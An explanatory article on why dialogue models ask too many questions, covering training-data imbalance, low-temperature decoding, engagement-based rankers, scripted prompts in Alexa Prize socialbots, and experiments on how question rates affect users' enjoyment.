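# Why chatbots ask too many questions, and how rebalancing the training data corrects it

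## What does it mean for a chatbot to collapse into questions?

Some chatbots answer almost every message with a question, and in the extreme case, every reply they can generate to a given message is a question. The habit comes partly from the conversations they were trained on, partly from the procedure that chooses among possible replies, and partly from designers who want the conversation to continue. The best-documented cases are social chatbots, which are built for casual conversation, especially those that competed in Amazon's Alexa Prize between 2017 and 2023. Current assistants have a related habit of offering more help after answering.

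A chatbot that has collapsed into questions keeps asking them even when the user wants an answer. Suppose a man tells it that he repotted his tomatoes at the weekend. It asks, "What kind do you grow?" He says cherry tomatoes, mostly for salads, and it asks, "What else do you put in your salads?" He says it varies, and that he is worried about brown spots on the leaves. It asks, "How long have you had a garden?" He says three years, and asks what the spots could be. It replies, "What do you think they are?" When he says he has no idea, it asks whether he has any other hobbies, and still doesn't suggest a cause for the spots.

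If the chatbot mixed statements in with its questions, the conversation might go like this. The chatbot says that tomatoes grow extra roots along a buried stem and asks which kind he has. He writes that they are cherry tomatoes, and it replies that those tend to ripen early, without asking another question. When he mentions the brown spots, it says that spots with rings often mean early blight, a fungal disease, and asks whether they started on the lowest leaves. He says they did, and it tells him to cut those leaves off and to water the soil rather than the plant. He asks whether he can still eat the tomatoes, and it says yes, as long as the fruit itself is sound.

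### Question rate and question collapse

The *question rate* is the share of a model's replies that contain at least one question to the user. It is 100% in the first conversation and 40% (two of five replies) in the second. A *question-only reply* consists entirely of questions, as all five replies in the first conversation do. A *mixed reply* contains both a statement and a question, like the one about early blight. The question rate counts both kinds equally, so a chatbot that answers every message fully and then adds a question also has a rate of 100%.

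In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues worked with PersonaChat, a collection of short chats in which paid volunteers play assigned characters and get to know each other. Questions appeared in 28.8% of the human replies and 50.0% of the baseline model's. When the researchers pushed a model towards questions as hard as their method allowed, the figure reached 99.5%.

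*Question collapse* is the state in which nearly all the replies a model generates for a given context are questions. Many systems generate several *candidates*, or alternative replies to the same message, and send only one. Because collapse concerns a single turn, an average over a conversation can hide it. For example, suppose two chatbots each generate twenty candidates per turn, send one at random and have a question rate of 80%. At every turn, four fifths of chatbot A's candidates are questions. If the candidates are independent draws, the chance that all twenty are questions is 0.8 to the twentieth power, about 1.2%, so a statement is almost always available. Chatbot B generates twenty questions at four turns out of five and twenty statements at the remaining one. Users of A and B see the same average, but at most of B's turns a rule that deletes questions would leave nothing to send.

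Two versions of Chirpy Cardinal, a social chatbot from Stanford University, show how much the two measures can differ in practice. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes the version built for the 2019 competition. The part of the system that talked about everyday life generated twenty candidate replies per turn and generally sent one that contained a question, so that the user had an obvious way to continue. If fewer than a third of the candidates contained a question, the developers took this as a sign that the model was not confident in asking one, and the system sent a statement and ended that stretch of the conversation. The many questions users heard were thus largely the developers' choice, since the candidates often included statements that could have been sent instead.

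The next version used a different model, a smaller copy of Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot. In *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, Chi, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) report that it tended to put one or more follow-up questions into every utterance, often on an unrelated topic. This is much closer to collapse, but two of the three sample replies they print contain no question. The third is a mixed reply that praises a user's choice of pizza topping, asks about cheese and names mozzarella as the bot's favorite.

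### What the questions are for

Most of the questions in these systems were social questions, meant to keep a chat going. *Alquist 4.0* (2021) describes a social chatbot designed to share surprising facts with users. Its developers found that a bare fact gave people little reason to respond, so they had a model write a follow-up question for each one. For example, the model added "Have you read it?" to the fact that *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* was the first book written on a typewriter. Saha, Das and colleagues give a similar reason in *Proto* (2021). Their users tended to give short, bland responses, so the chatbot had to move the conversation forward, and the best way to do that was to ask questions. The researchers also thought that a question in every turn might spoil the experience, so they built in ways to hold questions back.

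A clarifying question is one whose answer the assistant needs to do the task well. In a sample conversation from Saha and colleagues, the speech recognizer transcribed a user's name as "shell". The bot asked her to repeat it and got the correct name, Michelle. Otherwise it would have used the wrong name for the rest of the conversation. Later it checked that it had heard a film title correctly.

The closing offer comes after a complete answer and invites the user to ask for more. It is common in service dialogues, where people book tables or ask about hotels. *Leveraging Few-Shot Data Augmentation and Waterfall Prompting for Response Generation* (2023) counts 2,522 distinct questions asked by the system in one such dataset. Although 79% of these occur only once, five stock phrases, including "Is there anything else I can help you with?", make up 42% of all the questions asked. When the researchers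 removed the questions from the ends of the replies, performance on the longer replies improved, which suggests that the questions carried little of the content.

These kinds of questions have different causes and remedies. A model asks too many social questions when its training conversations are full of them or its developers' selection rule favors them, so the remedy is to change the data or the rule. Clarifying questions arise from missing information. It is difficult to tell when information really is missing, and a general cut in questions would do harm. Closing offers are largely a matter of manners and product design, and a developer can often remove one without changing the answer before it. Some questions serve more than one purpose. Every few turns, Saha and colleagues' bot asked whether the user wanted to stay with the current topic, partly to clarify and partly to prolong the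 chat. In their sample conversation, the user took the question as a chance to leave.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

The process starts with a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model behind Alquist's generated replies, DialoGPT, learned from 147 million exchanges on the discussion site Reddit. Such a model assigns a probability to any possible reply by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given everything before it:

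p(reply | conversation) = p(word 1 | conversation) × p(word 2 | conversation, word 1) × …

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Paranjape and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and a listener responds. Their model learned the listener's part. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce whatever the examples contain, so if the listeners often ask questions, the model will too.

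The system generates each candidate response by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. Paranjape and colleagues limited each draw to the most likely words that together held 90% of the probability. The candidates differ in wording but come from the same distribution, so if the context makes an opening such as "What" or "Do you" overwhelmingly likely, twenty candidates can all be questions.

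The next step is the filter, a hand-written rule that removes candidates. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) describes a simple one for the chatbot Meena. About a third of conversations with the base model contained repetition across turns towards the end, so the filter removed any candidate that shared a long sequence of words with an earlier turn. *Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021) used filters to remove profanity and claims that make no sense from a machine, such as having just been out to buy groceries.

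A ranker then scores the remaining candidates. Cho and colleagues trained theirs on nearly 54,000 candidates that annotators had labeled good or bad. On conversations it had not seen, its top choice was a good reply 69.5% of the time, compared with 54.9% for a random pick. They split the problem into producing at least one good candidate and having the ranker pick it. Question collapse is a failure of the first part, so a better ranker cannot fix it. Researchers can easily overlook turns with no good candidate. *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (2022) let annotators reject every candidate for a turn, then dropped those turns from the data.

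The system then sends the top-ranked reply. Saha and colleagues' system could also add a prepared question to that reply when the model seemed unable to take the topic further. The question rate in the messages users received therefore describes the whole system, and the language model inside it may ask far fewer questions.

### The Alexa Prize

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams, in September 2016. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), Amazon's own account of the first year, explains that anyone with an Alexa device could say "Alexa, let's chat" and reach one of the competing *socialbots* at random, without learning which team had built it. Amazon's software transcribed the user's speech, the team's system composed a reply, and Amazon's software read it aloud. Users could stop at any time, and were then asked to rate, from 1 to 5 stars,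 how they felt about speaking with this socialbot again (*On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, 2018). Between May and November 2017, people talked to the socialbots for more than 40,000 hours. Amazon's *socialbot grand challenge 2022* says that meeting the grand challenge required, among other things, a score of at least 4.0 out of 5 from a panel of judges. Ratings from ordinary users remained lower. *Advancing open domain dialog* reports that the best seven-day average in the fifth round, when teams could use large language models, was 3.50.

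Most of the early evidence about over-asking comes from this competition because members of the public talked for as long as they liked, every team received ratings and transcripts, and the teams published detailed descriptions of their systems, including their faults. Laboratory tests were much smaller. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) describes a contest in which crowdworkers held 100 conversations of four to six turns with each model.

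A single rating for a whole conversation cannot show which reply annoyed the user. People also speak to a device more tersely than they type. When Cho and colleagues tested their own bot, they often felt rushed because Alexa treated a pause for thought as the end of their turn. Terse users leave the bot to decide more of where the conversation goes, so questions are more useful to a socialbot than to an assistant that receives long typed messages.

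### How researchers count questions

The simplest method is to count a reply as containing a question if and only if it has a question mark, as See and colleagues did. This is easy to apply and repeat, but a question mark doesn't always show whether a sentence asks the user for something. The method would count "My sister said 'why not?' and booked the flight", which asks the user nothing, and miss "Tell me about your dog", which asks for an answer. In a sample conversation from Paranjape and colleagues, the bot says it would love to hear why the user likes cats. The sentence is grammatically a statement, but it counts as a question because it ends in a question mark.

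Lists of question words are a less reliable way to identify questions. See and colleagues also tried to steer a model with a list of words such as "how", "what" and "why", and found that discouraging those words suppressed harmless statements like "I'm learning how to knit". The ConvAI2 organizers counted both question marks and replies that began with a question word. One model began 107 replies with a question word in its 100 conversations, while humans began 12 that way. This second count misses questions like "Do you have any pets?" and any question that follows a statement, so it is a poor guide to the overall question rate.

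A parser, a program that analyzes the grammar of a sentence, can separate mixed replies from question-only ones. Alquist's developers split every turn in their training data into sentences and used the Stanford CoreNLP toolkit to label each one as a statement or a question. A turn with two statements followed by two questions became two turns. Quoted speech and misplaced sentence boundaries can still cause parsing errors. The developers also used the same toolkit to check whether their models produced the requested type of sentence, and measured accuracies between 76.2% and 99.0%. If the toolkit consistently mislabels some kind of sentence, the models will have learned the error and the test will count it as correct.

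Speech has no punctuation. Alexa's transcripts were in lower case without question marks and lost the rising tone that would have distinguished a question from a statement, so "you went to the beach" could be either. This affects counts of what users say, and any training data that comes from transcripts, more than counts of a bot's own written replies. Paranjape and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize users' questions from the words alone, and it reached an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are questions with the share of questions that are flagged. The team then added a question mark to the sentences the classifier flagged, because their reply model was much more likely to answer a question that had one.

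A language model can also label each reply, given the conversation and a definition. It can in principle recognize a quotation, or see that "Let me know if you want this as a table" is a closing offer although it has no question mark. But its labels depend on the wording of the definition, and it may label the same polite invitation as a question in one conversation and as a statement in the next. To find out how often it is wrong, researchers need a sample of replies that people have labeled by hand, large enough to include the awkward cases.

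## Why do dialogue models learn to ask so many questions?

Training data only partly explains why chatbots ask so many questions. The baseline model that See and colleagues trained on PersonaChat asked questions far more often than the people in that dataset. The procedure that picks a chatbot's words can overproduce the most likely patterns, a system that ranks candidate replies can favor those that keep people talking, and developers can add questions themselves.

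### Questions in the training conversations

The listeners in EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 24,856 conversations about emotional experiences, respond with questions more often than with anything else. In *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, Welivita and Pu (2020) took 20 conversations for each of eight basic emotions and had an annotator label every sentence the listeners wrote. Of the 521 sentences, 24.38% were questions, 22.46% acknowledged what the speaker had said and 9.60% expressed agreement.

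The share of replies that contain a question is probably higher than the share of sentences that are questions. For example, "Those symptoms are scary! Do you think it's Corona?" counts as one acknowledgment and one question, but it is a single reply. If every reply had two sentences and at most one question, about 49% of replies would contain a question.

Welivita and Pu also used a classifier to label the rest of the dataset, and found that questions and acknowledgments followed most opening messages, while agreement and suggestions became more common later. When a speaker opened with something sad or angry, the listener was much more likely to ask about it than to express a similar or opposite emotion. The classifier was right only about two thirds of the time, so these patterns are less reliable than the hand count. Still, they suggest that a model fine-tuned on the listeners' replies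 will learn to respond to emotional news with a question. It will learn less about what to do afterwards, because about 77% of the conversations have at most four turns and the listener rarely speaks more than twice.

BlenderBot was trained on both of these datasets, and a smaller copy of it put follow-up questions into almost every utterance in Stanford's 2022 socialbot. Saha and colleagues list BlenderBot's other training sources as Wizard of Wikipedia, in which people discuss facts, and a dataset that blends the skills from the other three. This training mix is consistent with the frequent questions, but doesn't prove what caused them.

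Film subtitles provide a more direct example of skewed data and a skewed model. In *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents*, Xie and Pu (2021) built a chatbot in which a predictor reads the conversation and picks one of 41 categories for the reply: 32 emotions, eight intents such as questioning, consoling and suggesting, and a neutral category. A second component then writes a reply of that type. When they trained the system on about three million dialogues from English subtitles, the predictor usually picked "questioning", which they attribute to the unbalanced mix of categories in the data. In one test dialogue, the last speaker welcomes a show's first contestants and asks who they are. The system replies, "Who are they? What do they look like?"

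The predictor's accuracy gives a rough estimate of how common questions were in the subtitles. It picked the right category for 39.6% of the replies in the subtitle test set. A predictor that always picked "questioning" would be right exactly as often as questions occurred, so if this one came close to doing that, an automatic classifier had labeled roughly 40% of the replies as questions. A category can become the usual prediction without being a majority if the other 40 categories split the rest.

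Xie and Pu's data preparation may have added to the imbalance. They set aside the million most emotional dialogues for a separate stage of training, and their measure of emotion did not count questions as emotional. The remaining dialogues therefore probably had a higher share of questions than films in general. Xie and Pu inferred that the imbalance caused the model to ask too many questions because its predictions were skewed in the same way as the data. Retraining the model on a balanced version of the same data would be a stronger test.

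A question may also be the safer choice when the right response is hard to predict. "What do you mean?" fits almost any message, so a model risks little by asking it. On the emotional dialogues, crowdworkers rated 30.7% of the subtitle-trained system's replies as good, compared with 29.3% for a version trained further on such dialogues.

### How decoding exaggerates a majority

A model that had learned its data perfectly, and drew each word strictly according to its probability, would ask questions about as often as the people it learned from. Developers often make the likely words likelier still, because improbable words can make a reply incoherent. One way to do this is to lower the *temperature*, T. The system raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If there are only two options, a question with probability p and a statement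 with probability 1 − p, the new probability of a question is:

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Suppose the model gives a question a probability of 0.6 and a statement 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares both numbers to get 0.36 and 0.16, so the question's new probability is 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. The effect on a set of twenty independent candidates is much larger:

| Setting | Probability of a question | Chance that all twenty candidates are questions |
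|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (no change) | 0.60 | 0.004% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.06% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.84 | 2.7% |
| Always take the likelier type | 1 | 100% |

Sampling at a low temperature can turn a mild preference for questions into question collapse without further training. It can also make questions rarer if they start out less likely than not. For example, a temperature of 0.5 reduces a question's probability from 0.4 to 0.31.

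This calculation treats the choice between a question and a statement as one decision, but a real model draws one word at a time, and the temperature acts on each draw. A reply that opens with "Do you" is usually a question, but one that opens with "That sounds fun" may stop there or go on to ask something. The figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how any particular chatbot will behave.

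### Why stock questions win

Questions were a minority in PersonaChat, so by the arithmetic above, a lower temperature should usually have made the model ask fewer questions than people do. One reason it might ask more is that small talk relies on a few stock questions, while statements vary with what the speaker has to say.

Suppose a chatbot has a 40% chance of asking a question, split evenly between "What do you do for work?" and "Do you have any pets?", and a 60% chance of making a statement, split evenly among thirty phrasings. Each question then has a probability of 0.20 and each statement only 0.02. Random draws would mostly produce statements, but the two most likely replies are both questions. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 for whole replies would raise the share of questions from 40% to 87%. The two-way calculation gave a fall to 31% because it added up the probabilities of all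 the statements first. A search for the most likely reply compares individual wordings, so each statement is compared with the other statements as well as with the questions.

See and colleagues' baseline model chose its replies using beam search. It built partial replies in parallel, keeping the twenty most probable at each step, to approximate the most probable complete reply. The researchers report that the model frequently asked generic questions such as "What music do you like?", a fault they associate with beam search, and often gave unrelated responses such as "Do you have any pets?"

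This fits the stock-wording explanation, but the comparison with human replies does not separate the effect of decoding from other influences, such as the model's additional training on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. The most generic reply is also not always a question. When a user mentioned studying law, the baseline replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" It added "How long have you been studying?" only when the researchers pushed it towards rarer words.

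*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence because it compares two ways of getting replies from the same model. The model was a version of BlenderBot with about three billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It sought information in 32.5% of its ordinary replies. When the researchers generated twenty candidate replies and picked the most probable one, the figure was 43.0%.

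Their measure is slightly broader than the question rate, since it includes requests such as "tell me about the dune". A language model labeled the replies, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. Each percentage comes from 200 replies, so the difference is 21 replies. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Rankers that reward engagement

A ranker can raise the question rate even when most candidate replies are statements. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced DialogRPT, a set of rankers trained on people's reactions to Reddit comments. The paper measured a comment's success in three ways: the number of direct replies, the length of the longest thread that followed, and upvotes minus downvotes.

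Raw counts would have been misleading, because early comments and comments in popular forums attract more attention whatever their quality. The researchers therefore compared pairs of comments that replied to the same message and appeared within an hour of each other. For each pair, the ranker gives a score h to the more successful comment, r⁺, and to the less successful one, r⁻. Training adjusts the ranker to increase the probability it assigns to the correct order:

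P(r⁺ beats r⁻) = e^h(r⁺) / (e^h(r⁺) + e^h(r⁻))

The full training set contained 133 million pairs, including some that taught a separate model to tell human replies from random or machine-written ones. Gao and colleagues show how the three feedback rankers scored several responses to the message "I love NLP!" (NLP is natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language):

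| Response | Direct replies | Thread length | Upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Me too!" | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.171 |
| "It's super useful and more and more powerful!" | 0.054 | 0.164 | 0.296 |
| "Can you tell me how it works?" | 0.644 | 0.696 | 0.348 |
| "Can anyone recommend a nice review paper?" | 0.687 | 0.562 | 0.332 |
| An offer of a free textbook, with a link | 0.319 | 0.409 | 0.612 |

The two questions score highest for direct replies and thread length, while the textbook scores highest for upvotes. In the training data, question marks and words such as "why", "how" and "what" were also among the features most typical of comments that started long threads. A developer who wants long conversations and ranks candidates by expected thread length will therefore tend to select questions, even if no one intended it.

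Replies and upvotes also measure different things. Across Reddit comments, the number of direct replies correlated at 0.86 with thread length but only 0.35 with upvotes. Gao and colleagues then asked annotators to choose between pairs of machine-written responses. The combination of the three scores that best matched their choices gave upvotes a weight of 1.0, thread length 0.48 and direct replies −0.50. Other things being equal, the annotators preferred responses less likely to attract many direct replies.

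DialogRPT shows what this type of ranker rewards, but not that such a ranker made any deployed chatbot ask more questions. Saha and colleagues' socialbot used only the DialogRPT model that scores whether a reply sounds human, so the scores for replies and threads cannot explain the bot's questions.

Pang and colleagues tested rewards of this type using 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot sent during its public deployment between August 2022 and January 2023, along with users' responses. For each of several signals, such as whether the user wrote back at least twenty words, they trained a classifier to predict which chatbot messages would succeed on that signal. BlenderBot then generated twenty candidate replies per turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted score. Crowdworkers compared these replies with the model's ordinary ones. The lead in the table's last column is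 the percentage of comparisons that the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| How the system chose the reply | Seeks information | Seeks information and is off-topic | Lead over ordinary replies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 32.5% | 3.0% | – |
| Most probable of twenty | 43.0% | 4.0% | +3.0 |
| User likely to reply at all | 47.5% | 5.0% | −1.0 |
| User likely to write 20 words or more | 46.0% | 4.5% | +12.0 |
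| User likely to write 5 words or more | 56.0% | 8.0% | +5.0 |
| 5 words or more, not negative | 60.0% | 8.0% | +8.5 |
| 5 words or more, positive | 41.0% | 3.5% | +6.5 |
| 5 words or more, joyful | 49.0% | 8.0% | +9.5 |

Every signal produced more information-seeking than the ordinary replies. The most probable candidate is a stricter comparison because it was also chosen from twenty. Compared with that candidate, the signals for any reply and for twenty words made little difference, and the signal for a positive response led to slightly fewer requests for information. The increases to 56% and 60% are harder to attribute to chance. Both came from classifiers for responses of at least five words, which a simple question can easily get. Twenty words are harder to get that way, which may be why the higher threshold led to fewer questions.

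The language model never changed in these experiments. The increase came entirely from selection among replies it could already write, which usually included questions. If 32.5% of its candidates sought information at every turn, twenty independent candidates would have a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one that did. A ranker that consistently scored questions even slightly higher would nearly always have one to select.

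More questions did not consistently mean better replies. The clearest improvements came from the signals for twenty words and for joy, at 46% and 49%. The signal for any reply brought no improvement and raised the share of controversial messages from 17.0% to 24.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that slightly irrelevant questions may have kept users engaged, which would explain why off-topic requests for information rose from 3% to 8% under three of the signals. They also tried to predict how many more messages a user would send in the conversation, but could not train an effective classifier. Their results therefore concern the user's next message and are weaker evidence about the effects of directly rewarding long conversations.

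Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters, rewarded long conversations. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict whether the user would continue after a given reply, then used it to choose each reply from a few candidates, usually four. In live tests, this increased the average number of user messages per session by up to 70%. They do not report how often the chatbot asked questions, so the longer conversations could have come from more questions, better stories or something else.

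They did find that session length is a poor guide to whether people come back. In one thirty-day test, a reward for continuing the conversation lengthened sessions by 23.6% and raised retention, the share of users still active on day 30, by 12.1%. A reward for replies that users did not ask the chatbot to regenerate lengthened sessions by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. If questions do lengthen sessions, a developer who looks only at session length could easily overestimate the value of asking them.

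So far these rewards have only been used to pick among candidate replies. Irvine and colleagues also planned to use new conversations to fine-tune the language model and the reward model in turn. If the reward favored questions, this could make them more common among the candidates, and the developer could no longer undo the habit by switching off the ranker. Pang and colleagues are more hopeful about repeated training, and argue that feedback from the next deployment could correct a chatbot that has started to ask too much. That depends on what the feedback measures. A user who answers "no, stop asking me things" has still written a five-word reply, which would count as a success if the signal is only whether the user replied, but as a failure if it is whether a classifier detects joy.

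### Questions added by design

Researchers prepared some of the questions in the Alexa Prize systems in advance, rather than leaving them all to a language model. To draw out users who gave short answers, Saha and colleagues prepared questions for nearly forty themes, such as aliens and ice cream, and their bot could attach up to three per theme to replies from its language models. If the bot had gone two turns without prompting the user, it could pass over the top-ranked reply for another highly ranked one that contained a prompt. To make the bot sound less like an interrogator, the researchers did not let it attach the prepared questions in two consecutive turns.

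In their sample conversation, 15 of the bot's 20 replies (75%) contain a question mark. The researchers' notes on each turn suggest that all but one of these questions came from scripts or stored prompts. Two replies about Kindles came straight from the neural models, and neither contains a question. However, the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and it is only one example.

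Design is the best-supported of the causes, because the developers wrote the rules and described them. It is less clear whether the rules solved the problem of short answers, since many of the prepared questions invite a yes or a no. When the bot asked whether the user enjoyed watching movies to unwind, she said "yes i do". It then asked whether she enjoyed documentaries, and she said "yes", so the bot had to find the next topic.

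## Do questions make people like a conversation more?

When strangers meet, the one who asks more questions tends to make a slightly better impression. The evidence that this applies to chatbots is weaker. Users enjoy conversations about equally over a wide range of question rates, and asking extra questions in live tests has not clearly raised users' ratings.

### People talking to people

In *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask* (2017), Huang, Yeomans and colleagues paired 398 strangers for fifteen minutes of instant messaging in a laboratory. They privately told one person in each pair to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. Those told to ask more had an average question rate of 39%, and those told to ask fewer had a rate of 22%. People with no instructions asked a question in 28% of their turns, almost the same rate as in PersonaChat.

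People liked frequent askers more, giving them an average score of 5.79, against 5.31 for those who asked few questions. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation. If you picked one partner at random from each group, there would be roughly a 60% chance that the frequent asker's partner gave the higher score. The askers did not expect this, and those who asked many questions predicted almost the same score as those who asked few.

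In a second experiment, held online, both people in each of 169 pairs were told to ask either many questions or few. Partners again liked the frequent askers more (6.02 against 5.79), whether they asked many questions themselves or few. Another 612 people then read the transcripts. They liked the frequent askers no more than the others, and preferred people who had answered a lot of questions. Researchers who evaluate chatbots often rely on annotators who read other people's conversations, and these annotators may miss some of the effect a question has on the person who receives it.

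The type of question also seems to matter. A follow-up question asks someone to say more about what they just said, such as "Have you ever been there before?" after a partner mentions a trip to Canada. A full switch question changes the subject. About 41% of the questions in the two experiments were follow-ups and 28% were full switches, but only the rate of follow-ups predicted liking. Huang and colleagues think this is because a follow-up shows that the asker has listened and cares about the answer. However, they did not assign the types at random, so people who ask follow-ups may be more likable for other reasons. If they are right, a chatbot that asks "Do you have any pets?" regardless of what the user just said should gain little from it.

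The researchers also analyzed recordings of 110 people on four-minute speed dates. Those who asked more follow-up questions received more offers of a second date. A follow-up rate eight percentage points higher went with about one more offer in twenty dates. However, the same person did not do clearly better on the dates where they asked more, so the link could reflect some other quality of the people who ask.

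*Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior* (Kluger and Malloy, 2019) reanalyzed these dates and found that asking more questions tended to go with fewer offers, at least for men. *It helps to ask* (Yeomans, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) replied that the critics had tested the wrong variables. The dispute concerns only the dating data, so it does not affect the two experiments. An independent audit found minor reporting errors but confirmed all the conclusions, and the journal then published a *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* in 2025.

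Even the frequent askers in these experiments had average question rates of only 39% and 46%, far below that of a chatbot that asks something in every reply. Huang and colleagues thought that liking might fall at some point, and suggested testing what happens when someone asks fifty questions. Alison Wood Brooks, one of the researchers, has since said in Toastmasters' *ask more better questions* (2025) that it is difficult to ask too many, but the question rates in her experiments were not high enough to test this.

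### Changing a chatbot's question rate

See and colleagues tested very low and very high question rates in a chatbot. They trained their PersonaChat model with eleven settings, each on examples with a different share of questions. This let them set the overall question rate without specifying when the model should ask one. The settings produced rates from 1.40% to 97.72%.

The model also repeated itself a lot, so the researchers penalized phrases it had already used. This lowered the top question rate to 79.67%, because many questions need phrases such as "do you" and "what is". An extra setting that relaxed the penalty raised the rate to 99.54%.

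More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version for six turns, then rated several qualities, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4. To measure engagingness, the researchers asked them how much they had enjoyed talking to their partner. The researchers adjusted all the scores for how generous or harsh each rater was.

| Question rate | Engaging | Interesting | Listens | Makes sense | Seems human |
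|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.84 | 2.76 | 3.10 | 3.49 | 2.46 |
| 17.3% | 2.88 | 2.79 | 3.14 | 3.55 | 2.46 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 2.83 | 3.24 | 3.59 | 2.40 |
| 65.7% | 2.99 | 2.92 | 3.11 | 3.47 | 2.35 |
| 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.66 | 2.94 | 3.53 | 2.35 |
| 99.5% | 2.74 | 2.74 | 3.00 | 3.45 | 2.19 |
| Human partner | 3.04 | 2.92 | 3.32 | 3.68 | 3.35 |

The most engaging version asked a question in 65.7% of its replies, more than twice the human rate of 28.8% in the dataset. But each score is uncertain by about 0.1, so the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 0.15. The most engaging version scored only 0.11 higher than the version that asked in 48.9% of its replies. It scored 0.25 higher than the version that almost always asked, but even that difference is less than twice the uncertainty. The results could mean that enjoyment peaks when about two thirds of replies contain a question,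 or that it hardly changes until the chatbot asks nearly all the time.

Human partners were more engaging than any chatbot, although people in the dataset asked far fewer questions than the best chatbot did. The chatbot may have done better with more questions because its statements were poor, so replacing some of them did little harm. Before fine-tuning, it had learned from only about 79 million words of Twitter messages, a tiny amount by current standards. A chatbot with more interesting things to say might do best with fewer questions.

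The researchers also improved the chatbot without adding questions. The original version asked a question in 80.9% of its replies and scored 2.29 for engagingness. Reducing its repetition raised the score to 2.82 and lowered the question rate to 50.0%. A version with stricter limits on repetition scored 2.97 with a question rate of 44.6%, and one that favored rarer words scored 2.96 with a rate of 45.5%. These last two scores are practically the same as the best result from adjusting the question rate.

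The most engaging question rate may also not be the best overall. A question gives the user something to talk about, which may make the chat more enjoyable, but it can replace a response to what the user just said. The chatbot scored highest for listening at the 48.9% setting and seemed least human when it asked almost every time. With engagingness and listening weighted equally, the 48.9% setting would score 3.06 and the 65.7% setting 3.05. These differences are also too small to show which setting is better, but the most suitable rate depends on what the chatbot is for.

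Only 11.9% of the crowdworkers who chatted with the most extreme version said it asked about them too much. See and colleagues warn that people may be less tolerant in ordinary conversation, because the task instructed both sides to get to know each other.

### Personal questions in a live socialbot

In *Let's Get Personal*, Bowden and Walker (2023) tested two kinds of playful question in Athena, a socialbot from the University of California, Santa Cruz, during the Alexa Prize. The users had chosen to talk to a chatbot at home. One kind of question offered a choice, such as whether the user would rather own a lion or a gorilla. The other was an open-ended hypothetical, such as which food the user would make healthy. Athena gave its own opinion after the user answered. In each test, three quarters of the traffic went to a version with one kind of question, and a quarter to a version with neither.

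The team later tried to fit the questions to each user's interests. In *Active Listening*, Bowden, Fan and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write roughly 19,000 questions, called PerQs, on more than 400 interests that Athena had detected in its users. Athena might ask a user who liked art whether a piece of art had ever made them emotional. The live test compared a version of Athena that could ask every kind of question with one that lacked these deeper personal questions and a separate set based on fun facts.

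The table shows the average rating out of 5, with the average number of exchanges in parentheses. The figures for conversations without any of the tested questions are calculated from the other averages.

| Questions tested | Version without them | Version with them, all conversations | None asked | At least one asked | At least three asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you rather | 3.78 (22) | 3.71 (22) | 3.55 (12) | 3.94 (37) | 4.38 (72) |
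| Hypothetical | 3.72 (21) | 3.70 (22) | 3.60 (12) | 3.84 (36) | 4.03 (75) |
| Deep personal and fun-fact | 3.41 (22) | 3.48 (22) | 3.31 (9) | 3.60 (32) | 3.76 (45) |

Both papers conclude that the questions improved ratings and length, based largely on the last two columns. But a conversation has to last long enough to reach the questions, and people who are enjoying themselves stay longer. Athena asked at most one would-you-rather question per topic, so a conversation that contained three had covered at least three topics. The researchers compared these conversations with all those from the other version, including the short ones, so the questions would appear to improve ratings and length even if they had no effect.

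A fairer comparison includes all the conversations with each version. In the first two tests, neither the ratings nor the lengths differed significantly. In the third, the version with the questions scored 0.07 higher, and its conversations were not longer on average. With 883 conversations in one group and 770 in the other, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The conversations that included a question scored above the other version's average and those without one scored below it, so the differences roughly cancel out. One would expect this if the questions only separated long conversations from short ones.

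The tests do not show that personal questions are useless. About 59% of the conversations in the first two tests ended before the bot asked one, which would reduce any measured benefit. Athena also already asked many questions. In Bowden and Walker's excerpt from its standard introduction, the bot asks the user something in ten of its eleven replies. The tests therefore measured the effect of adding a few questions to many, and a bot that rarely asked any might have gained more.

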